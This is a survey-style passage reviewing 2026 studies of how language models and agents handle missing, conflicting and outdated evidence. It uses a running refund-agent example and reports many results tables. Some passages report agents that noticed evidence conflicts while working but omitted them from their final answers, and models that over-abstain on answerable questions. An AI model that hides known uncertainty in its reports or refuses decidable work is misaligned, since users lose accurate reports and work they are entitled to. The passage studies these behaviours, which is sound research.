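Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested how models respond to professional-looking data that can't settle a question. He asked twelve models whether a stock would close higher ten trading days later. The price movements happened after the models were trained, and half were rises. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. He warned them in the prompt that the search tool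 couldn't return information about the future.

Aggarwal asked about 40 cases with different amounts of data. The full panel included common trading indicators, such as moving averages and trading volume.

| Data shown | Models chose to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different stock | 3.5% |

The models ignored data that was plainly about the wrong stock, so longer prompts alone can't explain the increase. In a test with cryptocurrencies, the models answered more often as the number of indicators grew, from 0% of the time with none to 50% with seven.

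A separate comparison used 24 market events. The models chose to answer in 37.6% of cases with a real panel and 36.8% with a panel of false numbers, all taken from an earlier date for the same asset. The baseline rate was 24.5%. Aggarwal sometimes describes the baseline as having no panel, but his methods section shows that it had a smaller one, with the price, its recent change and two indicators. This probably explains why the rate is so much higher than the 6.5% for a question without data.

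The rates were similar for real and invented panels, so the increase didn't depend on the figures being true. This doesn't show that the models were careless about false data, because Aggarwal had made the invented figures consistent with each other and nobody could have spotted the substitution from the panel alone. The refund agent could react in the same way to a file full of order histories, payment records and customer details, even if the delivery record is missing.

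The averages hide sharp differences between models. Three models, two of them from OpenAI, answered in at least 88% of cases whatever they saw, and account for nearly all of the 24.5% baseline. Four never answered, although most of one model's replies were unreadable and counted as not answering. Two others responded weakly to the panel. Most of the increase came from three Claude models:

| | Smaller panel | Real full panel | Full panel with false indicators |
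|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

These patterns depended on the questions. In another experiment, with questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered an unpredictable question, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of them. Haiku chose to search for a third of the unpredictable questions, although no search could have settled them.

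A model can also choose to answer without being confident. In the original experiment, the share of cases the model answered rose by 48 points, but the average distance between its stated probability and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. In only 7.5% of the cases with a full panel did the model give an answer with a probability at least 15 points from 50%. Most answers were therefore something like "54% likely to rise", which is little more useful to a client than a refusal to predict. This mistake is fairly harmless when a person reads the reply. It matters more if the agent's software places a trade whenever the model answers, because the confidence score barely reflects the model's change in behaviour.

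The probabilities were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. Their AUROC was 0.346, so they tended to be higher for stocks that fell than for stocks that rose. That probably reflects the period Aggarwal chose. The models' predictions mostly agreed and followed recent trends, so they would all have been wrong together if those trends reversed.

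The models could usually tell that the question was unpredictable if they first considered whether it was. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before deciding what to do, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then almost never answered. With the full panel, this instruction reduced how often they answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

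All of this comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. The questions also involve randomness that more evidence can't remove, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model with a large but incomplete file would fetch the one record that could settle the matter.

### Declining what can be answered

A model that always declines would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions. Aggarwal therefore also asked questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. The twelve models declined none of 864 such questions, and almost all their answers were correct. This rules out a general reluctance to answer, but the questions only required reading a number off the panel. AbstentionBench also found that most models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

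Some of the newest models abstain much more. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Astra had the largest increase, 11.1 points, from 63% to about 74%. Only the increases for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

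Not all of Astra's abstentions were mistakes, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to say so even if the answer is on the list. But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model has noticed what is missing. A better measure is how much more often it abstains when evidence is missing than when it is present. A shop could measure this by giving its agent the same refund files with and without the delivery record. An agent that refused to decide on 74% of the incomplete files and 63% of the complete ones would look cautious, but most of its refusals would have nothing to do with the missing record. It would also delay many refunds that the shop already had enough evidence to approve.

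## What happens to confidence when the evidence conflicts?

With missing evidence, an agent has too little to go on. With conflicting evidence, it has more than one answer to choose from. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts conflicts by where the incompatible answers come from, following a 2024 survey:

- Two documents disagree. The carrier logged the parcel as delivered, and the warehouse logged it as returned.
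- A document disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge. The shop's policy allows 14 days, but most policies in the training text allow 30.
- The model disagrees with itself. Asked how long customers usually have to claim, it answers 30 days. Asked whether day 20 is usually too late, it answers yes.

According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), documents often contradict a model because the facts changed after training, in which case the document is usually right. Models contradict themselves mainly because their training text contains contradictions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose this kind of conflict because the answers vary.

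Two documents can also seem to disagree when both are right. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types of conflict between documents, including differences in time, differences in perspective, and ambiguity. A 30-day policy and a 14-day policy might apply on different dates, and "delivered" and "returned" might refer to two parcels in the same order. An agent that checks the dates and parcel numbers can resolve such conflicts without becoming less confident.

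### When confidence should fall

Suppose the refund agent starts with no view on whether the parcel arrived, and each log is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. If the carrier's log records a delivery, the agent should be 90% confident that the parcel arrived. If the warehouse log then contradicts it, confidence should fall to 50%. If the warehouse log is instead right only 60% of the time, confidence should fall only to 86%.

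Sometimes confidence should rise when the evidence conflicts. For example, the warehouse log might include a note that the driver scanned the parcel by mistake on Monday and brought it back, which would also explain the carrier's record.

Confidence can also rise because the second document supports the answer the model favored from training. Suppose a model is 80% confident from its training that the answer to a question is yes. It reads a document that says no and is right 90% of the time. The odds of yes fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so the model should now answer no with 69% confidence. A second, equally reliable document says yes and cancels the first, so the model should return to yes with 80% confidence. The model is rightly more confident than it was after one document, even though the evidence now conflicts.

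### Health questions with two documents

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measured how models' confidence changes when documents disagree. It used 920 yes/no health questions, each with two web documents, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question with no document, with each document alone, and with both documents in each order. When there were documents, the prompt told the model to answer only YES or NO from the context. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of those two words to add up to 1 and used the larger one as the confidence score.

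The table shows averages over the six models.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

Confidence was least useful when the model saw only the incorrect document. The prompt then contained no visible conflict, although the document often contradicted what the model had learned in training. When the model saw both documents, with the correct one first, confidence was a better guide than when it saw no documents.

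The next table shows how average confidence and accuracy changed when the researchers added the second document. The changes in accuracy are calculated from the first table.

| Document already present | Document added | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct, placed first | +0.6 points | +40.0 points |
| Incorrect | Correct, placed second | −0.6 points | +28.9 points |
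| Correct | Incorrect, placed second | −4.8 points | −9.1 points |
| Correct | Incorrect, placed first | −6.0 points | −20.2 points |

Adding an incorrect document to a correct one lowered confidence in every model, as it should, but by much less than it lowered accuracy. Adding a correct document in front of an incorrect one made four models (Phi-4 and the three Qwen models) more certain. Their confidence rose by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the increase was clearer in the logit margin, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two possible answers' probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, this margin rose by 3.9 on average. A rise of that size barely changes the probability when the model is already nearly certain, since a margin of 5 means 99.3% confidence and a margin of 9 means 99.99%.

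These models were usually right without documents, so they might have become more certain because the correct document agreed with their training, as in the example of the model that was 80% sure. But a model that simply weighed the evidence would react the same way whichever document came first, and only one of the four, Qwen3.5-9B, reacted almost identically in both orders. Phi-4's margin rose by 0.9 when the added document came first and fell by 1.3 when it came second. Qwen3-4B's margin also rose in one order and fell in the other. Han and colleagues conclude that certainty often depends much more on which document dominates the model's answer than on whether the documents disagree.

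All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average. The difference was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the latter could be due to chance. Reversing the documents changed the models' answers on an average of 18.6% of the questions, but average confidence changed by only about one point. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that changed its answer was wrong in one of the two orders.

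One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol (the reference answer is yes). Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 1.000 when the correct document came first and 0.000 when the incorrect one did, both rounded to three decimal places. Yet the documents hardly contradict each other. One says that the right workouts can raise HDL, the protective form of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, while the other says that exercise doesn't *directly* lower cholesterol. A careful reader could accept both and wouldn't be certain of either yes or no.

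The format partly explains these results. The models couldn't reply that the documents disagreed, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in two of the Qwen models. Larger models that can explain their answers might do better. Still, two other papers found that uncertainty can fall when it should rise. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) looked at cases in which retrieved documents made a model's answer worse. Semantic entropy should have risen, but fell in all nine comparisons. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), conflicting evidence about a sweeping claim on blue light strengthened a Qwen model's position, and its entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

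### Alzheimer's or depression?

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) is a pilot study of verbalised confidence in one small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Nazzal wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients whose memory problems could come from Alzheimer's disease or from depression. The evidence pointed strongly or moderately towards either diagnosis, or was evenly balanced. Each description was also clear, contained conflicting signs, or left out something useful, such as a relative's account or the results of memory tests. Each of the 15 combinations had three descriptions, and the model saw each description in three prompt formats, giving nine trials per combination.

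Excluding the evenly balanced cases, which have no right answer, the model was right in 93.5% of 108 trials, with an average confidence of 78.4%. Confidence was informative overall (AUROC 0.876). But in the nine trials that combined moderate evidence for Alzheimer's with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right only four times (44%), with an average confidence of 73%. In the reverse case, moderate evidence for depression with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's, it was right all nine times.

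After adjusting for how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, Nazzal reports that missing information significantly lowered the model's confidence, by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect (0.1 points, p = 0.94). Without that adjustment, the published averages are about 81% in clear cases, 77% in conflicting cases and 71% in cases with missing information. Contrary evidence therefore did lower the model's confidence, but apparently only as far as it shifted the overall balance of evidence. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a confidence score need not reflect how much the evidence conflicts.

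The 44% figure is an illustration and can't be treated as an error rate, because the nine trials came from only three invented patients and the model made only seven errors in the whole experiment. Newer models gave different results. GPT-5.5 got all 108 trials right, with an average confidence of 78.6%.

### Repeated and early evidence

As with the witnesses who all repeated one log entry, documents that copy each other should count for less than documents that agree independently.

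Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this distinction. He collected 1,635 controversial yes/no questions with about nine web extracts each. In one experiment on a sample of 200 questions, he gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were either distinct extracts or paraphrases of a single extract. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

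| | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Repetition was more persuasive than variety in all four models, except that distinct documents were more effective for Llama when there were no more than about two. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made them clearer than the original web text. The models that labelled the extracts had rated three-quarters of them as weak evidence.

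Repetition had less influence when the model began with one document on each side. In that case, Llama responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. When one document supported Llama's initial answer and another opposed it, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer if the supporting document came first.

When Naphade asked the models to look for contradictions, they recognised in about 90% of cases that the documents conflicted. They were much worse at identifying what had influenced them. He asked Llama which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each one in turn to check. Llama named the right document for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among roughly nine documents. A refund agent that says it relied mainly on the carrier's log may therefore be mistaken.

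*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* also found that seven models consistently preferred earlier evidence. But *MillStone* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which larger models favoured later evidence, so developers can't assume that a model will always favour the first document. They can reverse the order of the documents and see whether the answer changes. In Han and colleagues' experiment, this check would have exposed about half of the errors that models made when the incorrect document came first, but only about a fifth of those they made when the correct document came first. The check can't detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

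### Claims that leave out contrary sources

A written report can mention that the evidence conflicts, while a yes/no answer cannot. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often reports fail to mention it. A language model splits the report into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

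The method gives two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of conflicting claims. The second is the average, across claims, of the share of documents that contradict the claim, counting only documents that support or contradict it.

Suppose the refund agent writes, "The carrier delivered the parcel. The customer claimed in time." The carrier's log supports the first claim and the warehouse log contradicts it. The policy supports the second claim, and no other document bears on it. The first score is 1/2, and the second score is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. If the agent instead writes, "The carrier logged a delivery, but the warehouse logged a return," both logs support the sentence and it adds nothing to either score. Under many earlier measures, "The carrier delivered the parcel" would count as fully supported, because one supporting document is enough.

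On 2,293 claims with known labels, the method detected 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from web pages that disagreed. About half the claims in these reports were conflicting. Telling the models to hedge, name their sources and mention disagreements hardly helped. With the most detailed instructions, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

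Those small changes may reflect how the score is calculated more than how the reports differ. The method may split a sentence such as "Study A found a benefit; study B found none" into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicting, even though the report presents both sides. The method also gives every document equal weight, so an honest report can score badly because one of its sources is a conspiracy website.

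Telling a model about specific conflicts helped more than giving it general advice. On TruthfulQA, a test based on popular misconceptions, four models answered from search results, received a list of conflicts in their answers, and tried again. On questions where a conflict was detected, they corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of their right ones wrong. One of those errors involved a model that first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After seeing the list of conflicts, it switched to the majority view because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing was illegal.

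### Agents that notice a conflict but don't report it

An agent can come across a conflict early in a task and leave it out of its final answer many steps later. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, examined this with five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. They used three measures:

- *Identify* concerns the steps before the final answer. A language model acting as judge looks for a step where the agent names a specific disagreement, admits that its earlier belief was wrong, or names a fact it couldn't find. The score is the F1 for separating tasks with a conflict from tasks without one.
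- *Solve* is the share of agents' runs with an identified problem in which the agent then made another tool call, never repeated a call exactly, and finished within the step limit. The call doesn't have to settle the conflict.
- *Escalate* is the share of wrong answers on conflict tasks in which the final message tells the user about a specific disagreement or alternative answer.

In the controlled part of the study, the researchers first asked each model factual questions without documents and kept the ones it answered the same way in free text and in multiple-choice form. They then gave the model each of these questions with two contradictory passages, one of which supported its answer. For comparison, they also gave it the same question with two correct passages that agreed.

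| | Accuracy, contradictory passages | Accuracy, agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 3.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.5% | 60.0% |

Every agent lost more than 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is absent because it gave no usable answers when the researchers tested it without documents. The accuracies under conflict are surprisingly low, because if one of the two passages is right, an agent that picked one at random should be right about half the time. The way the researchers selected or graded the questions probably contributed, so conflict alone probably doesn't explain these losses.

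In the other part of the study, conflicts arose naturally during long research tasks from the GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp benchmarks. The researchers chose tasks for which the model already had a wrong answer and kept to it when asked again. The comparison tasks were questions that the model could answer correctly from memory or had no firm answer to. Some agents did worse on the conflict tasks, but others did better. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, solved 14.0% of the conflict tasks on BrowseComp and 3.0% of the comparison tasks. Because the two sets contain different questions, differences in difficulty could explain such gaps in either direction.

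Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the Claude Code harness, is the clearest example of an agent that noticed conflicts but didn't report them. On BrowseComp, it scored 90.0% on Identify and zero on Escalate. It got about 52 of the 116 conflict tasks wrong, and the judge found no specific disagreement or alternative in any of those final answers. The refund agent would do the same if it noted while working that the two logs disagreed, then told the customer only that the carrier had delivered the parcel.

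More accurate agents tended to escalate less. Across the combinations of agent and benchmark, a fitted curve for escalation falls from about 38% at the lowest accuracy to under 10% at the highest. Some of the points behind it are very uncertain. Claude solved nine of its eleven conflict tasks on GAIA, so its 50% escalation rate there represents one of only two wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues also looked at when the relevant answers first appeared. In runs that ended wrongly, the agent's first mention of the correct answer was most often in the first tenth of the steps. This suggests that many agents came across the right answer early and then lost track of it, although mentioning an answer isn't the same as recognising a conflict.

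Model judges made most of these assessments. When three people checked 50 examples for each measure, the main judge's verdict matched their majority verdict on 70% of the Identify examples and 72% of the Escalate examples. The people agreed with each other on 76% and 85%, respectively. The researchers chose difficult examples, so agreement on the full data is probably higher.

The judge's instructions for Escalate also excluded replies of "I don't know" or "please verify this", which name no specific conflict, and replies that gave only a name or number. An agent could therefore score low without sounding sure. The study can't show whether the model or the harness is responsible for losing a conflict, because the researchers didn't run every model in every harness.

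### Asking agents to report conflicts

Sun and colleagues then added a short paragraph to each agent's instructions, telling the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, identify which pieces of evidence disagreed with each other, and state any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. The table shows results on the MoNaCo conflict tasks.

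| | Escalation before | Escalation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

These models could evidently report conflicts when told to. If we treat accuracy as the share of right answers (MoNaCo also gives partial credit), the new instructions reduced the number of wrong answers GPT-5 gave without naming a conflict from about 69 to about 30 per 100 tasks. They also reduced its right answers by about seven per 100. A shop might accept that trade-off if a person reads the warnings and can check the records, but not if its software ignores everything except "approve" or "refuse".

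The instructions had little effect on Claude on BrowseComp, where its escalation rose only from zero to 3.9% and its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5's accuracy also fell on the MoNaCo comparison tasks, from 50.2% to 37.3%, so the loss wasn't limited to tasks with a known conflict. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between the two sets of instructions were statistically significant.

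The higher escalation rates also don't show that the warnings were well targeted. Sun and colleagues measured escalation only among wrong answers to conflict tasks, so an agent that named an alternative in every reply would score 100%. To judge whether GPT-5's warnings are useful, we would also need to know how often it warns when its answer is right.

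## Do agents notice when the world has changed since they looked?

An agent can collect every record it needs, find that they all agree, and still decide wrongly because something changed before it acted. The change can take three forms:

- A value goes stale. The agent reads that customers have 30 days to claim, and the shop then cuts the period to 14 days.
- The rule that links actions to outcomes changes. The "refund" button used to return money to the customer's card, but since a software update it issues store credit.
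- New cases differ from those on which the shop calibrated the confidence score. The shop tested the score on clothing orders, and now it sells furniture too.

### Why old observations can't reveal a change

A confidence score comes from the model and the text it already has, so a policy change that the agent hasn't seen can't affect it. The score can be right on average over many mornings, but it can't show on which mornings the shop changed its policy.

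The score can change once new evidence reaches the model. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 1,000 numbers that averaged 300, followed by numbers that averaged 700. The average of the model's predictions quickly moved to the new level, while their spread increased and took about 300 tokens to settle down again. The token probabilities therefore reflected both the change and some temporary uncertainty. But the model received the new numbers directly in its prompt, whereas the refund agent would have to decide to open the policy again.

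### How fast confidence should fall with age

An agent can lower its confidence without seeing a change if it knows how old a record is and how often such records change. Suppose a record changes once every 24 hours on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment. The probability that it hasn't changed after t hours is e^(−t/24), which is about 0.78 after six hours. If the agent was 98% confident in the record when it read it, and any change makes the record wrong, its confidence should now be 0.98 × 0.78, or about 76%.

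The same calculation gives the following figures for other ages and rates of change, always starting from 98%.

| Hours since reading | Changes once a day | Changes once a week | Changes once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 6 | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| 24 | 36% | 85% | 95% |

The right level of confidence also depends on what a change does. If only one change in three would affect the decision, confidence after six hours at the daily rate should be 90% instead of 76%. If the record is a yes/no field that switches back and forth, a second change restores the original value, so confidence should be 79%.

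Real changes happen at uneven rates. A shop is more likely to revise its policy on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night, and a carrier's record changes often while a parcel is moving but hardly ever after delivery. A developer would therefore need to estimate a separate rate for each kind of record from its history, and the estimate would be poor for a policy that has changed only once.

### Facts that changed after training

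What a model learned in training is also an old observation, made when its training ended. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 1,342 facts that tend to change, such as who coaches a football club or heads a government. The models' training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

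Token entropy, semantic entropy and two methods that read the models' internal states were almost useless for picking out the facts that had changed, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. But a probe trained specifically on examples of changed and unchanged facts reached between 0.83 and 0.95 on other facts, depending on the model.

This is surprising, because the models couldn't have learned about events after their training. The probe may have detected signs that a fact was likely to change soon, for example that a coach had already been in the job for several years. It would then be estimating the chance of a change without observing one, much like the calculation above. Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. When two models received the same question, the probe nearly always gave a higher score to the model whose training ended before the change than to the one whose training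 ended after it.

Old documents can also mislead a model that has newer knowledge. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), adding an outdated passage to a question often pulled models back towards the old answer. A saved copy of last year's refund policy could have the same effect.

### A value that changes during the task

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested agents that work through a browser in a simulated workplace. The software shows the agent a value, then changes the underlying record without announcing it when the agent moves on to the booking or claim form. The agent can see the new value by going back to the original page.

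In one task, an agent arranges a clinic appointment using emails, a calendar and a booking site, and the location of a session changes while the agent is working. Just before confirming, the agent sees either nothing extra, a reminder to verify the location with a link to the record, or that reminder and link plus the new location.

In the other task, the agent approves insurance claims. It should pay the amount claimed minus a deductible, up to the policy's current limit. For a claim of £900 with a deductible of £100, the right payment is £800 if the limit is £1,000, but £600 if the limit has fallen to £600. Before approving, the agent either sees the current policy or gets no extra information.

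| | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 could do the clinic task, since it succeeded 15 times out of 16 with the new location in view. But it followed the link in only one of the 16 tasks that included a reminder. Showing the location worked significantly better than giving a reminder, even after correcting for all twelve tests in the paper (p = 0.003), while the difference between a reminder and nothing extra could easily be chance. Showing the location also saved the agent some steps and made the contradiction with the earlier value obvious, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

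On the insurance claims, Opus 5 reopened the policy every time without a reminder. This may be because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. Because of this difference, the results don't show that Opus 5 is more careful with claims than with appointments, but they do suggest that whether an agent checks again depends heavily on the task and its instructions.

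Sonnet 5 applied the old limit in nine of the ten claims when it saw nothing extra. Its improvement to nine correct claims was significant in the researchers' preregistered test (p = 0.008), but not after correction for all twelve tests (p = 0.08). The researchers chose that stricter correction only after they had the insurance results. Gemini's improvement was not significant even without the correction (p = 0.06).

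These experiments are small, with one run per task and condition. At each step, the model received a short memo and its recent actions instead of its full log, which may have made it harder to keep track of what it had read and when. The automatic grader also has limits. When another AI agent deliberately corrupted 39 records of test runs, the grader caught 25 and accepted 12 as valid, although Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the verdicts that agent expected. In the main experiments, a second scoring program written by the same team agreed with every result it could check.

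### Evidence that agents see but don't use

The clinic agent usually failed because it didn't look again. In other cases, agents come across signs of a change but don't connect them with what they read earlier. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information makes a memory out of date without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a customer whose file gives an address in Leeds might later mention her new landlord in Bristol. The questions test whether a model recognises that the memory is out of date, rejects a question that assumes it still holds, and uses the new information in later tasks. The best model got 55.2% right overall.

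Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work at a computer's command line. They took tasks that an agent had completed, found an assumption behind each solution, such as how a tool behaves, and made it false, checking that the task was still solvable. Agents did much worse on the altered tasks. They often encountered evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their approach.

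Agents may miss changes partly because they make little use of information they weren't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, left complete solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. In more than 90% of attempts on another benchmark, AppWorld, agents read that a certain command would return the whole solution, but they used that command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided a ready-made solution because it looked like cheating, so these figures could overstate how often agents overlook a change.

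### When the rule changes

An agent can discover a new rule from the results of its actions, but sometimes only after a delay. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) distinguishes explicit drift, in which an action visibly produces a different outcome, from implicit drift, in which the outcome looks the same but has different consequences. If the refund button starts returning an error, the drift is explicit. If it still displays "refund issued" but now issues store credit, the drift is implicit, and the agent may not notice until customers complain.

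*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can detect a new rule from its results. Each of the 256 test episodes presents 96 cases, in 12 batches of eight. Each case has eight numerical fields, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule that uses only some of the fields determines which action is best. Before each batch, the agent may invent test cases and see how well every action would do on them. After the batch, it sees how well its own choices did.

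After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One field that mattered stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. Suppose the shop's agent has learned that refund claims on expensive orders and from new customers need closer checks. After the change, order value no longer matters, delivery area does, and claims from new customers need fewer checks than others.

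The paper's main score, "calibrated accuracy", does not measure confidence. It gives partial credit for actions that are nearly the best, then rescales the total so that random choices average 0% and perfect choices get 100%. If random choices would earn half the available credit and an agent earns 80%, its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. This is the "rescaled score" in the table. Recognition is an F1 score for how well the agent identified what had changed.

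| | Best action chosen | Rescaled score | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.7% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.0% | 52.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.5% | 35.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38.0% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 8.1% | 6.3% |

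In the first batch after the change, the rescaled score fell by an average of 26.9 points for the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance. None of the six had fully recovered by the last two batches, when they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

Without the rule change, the average score over whole episodes was 6.2 points higher. The gain was 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but almost zero for GPT-6 Sol. The average gain is much smaller than the immediate drop after the change, partly because it includes the batches before the change and partly because the weakest models had learned too little for the change to lower their scores much. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in learning any rule at all. When the rule still changed, leaving the earlier cases and their results in view raised the average score by 9.4 points.

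The agents also described the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the relevant episodes, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's episodes. Agents were better at noticing that a different field mattered than at noticing that a field's effect had reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they noticed the new field but missed the reversal, and in 4.1% they noticed the reversal but missed the new field.

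The most direct way to detect a new rule is to repeat an old test case, because a different result for the same input shows that something has changed. Each model was usually better at recognising changes in episodes where it repeated more of its earlier tests. But the agent also had to interpret the repeated tests correctly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 tests per episode and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 10, yet Gemini recognised more of the changes. Forcing all the agents to run more tests of any kind lowered the average score by two points.

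Yin and Du's system automates this comparison. It stores the past outcomes of each action in each situation. If several outcomes that used to be rare occur in a row, it repeats the action to learn its current effect and replaces the old memories. When it can't repeat the action, as would be the case with refunds, it sets the old memories aside and waits for a similar situation. Learning the new pattern can take many repetitions if outcomes vary. For an action with two possible outcomes, by the paper's formula, 220 repetitions are enough to estimate each probability to within ten percentage points with 95% certainty. If the action always has the same result, one repetition is enough.

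Telling an agent about a change doesn't guarantee that it will cope. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a grid game whose log records shifts in the environment. No model won more than half of its games. But the models also faced hidden rules, noisy observations and unreliable movements, so the main results don't show how much harm the shifts did.

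### Confidence before and after a change

We found no study that measured an agent's stated confidence before and after its environment changed. We therefore do not know whether the clinic agent was as sure of an outdated location as of a current one, or whether the agents whose scores dropped in AdaExploreBench also became less confident.

The closest evidence comes from *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tracked stated confidence during long tasks in which nothing changed. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Because confidence fell even though nothing had changed, a test of confidence after a change would need to compare changed and unchanged versions of the same task.

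### Discounting old evidence

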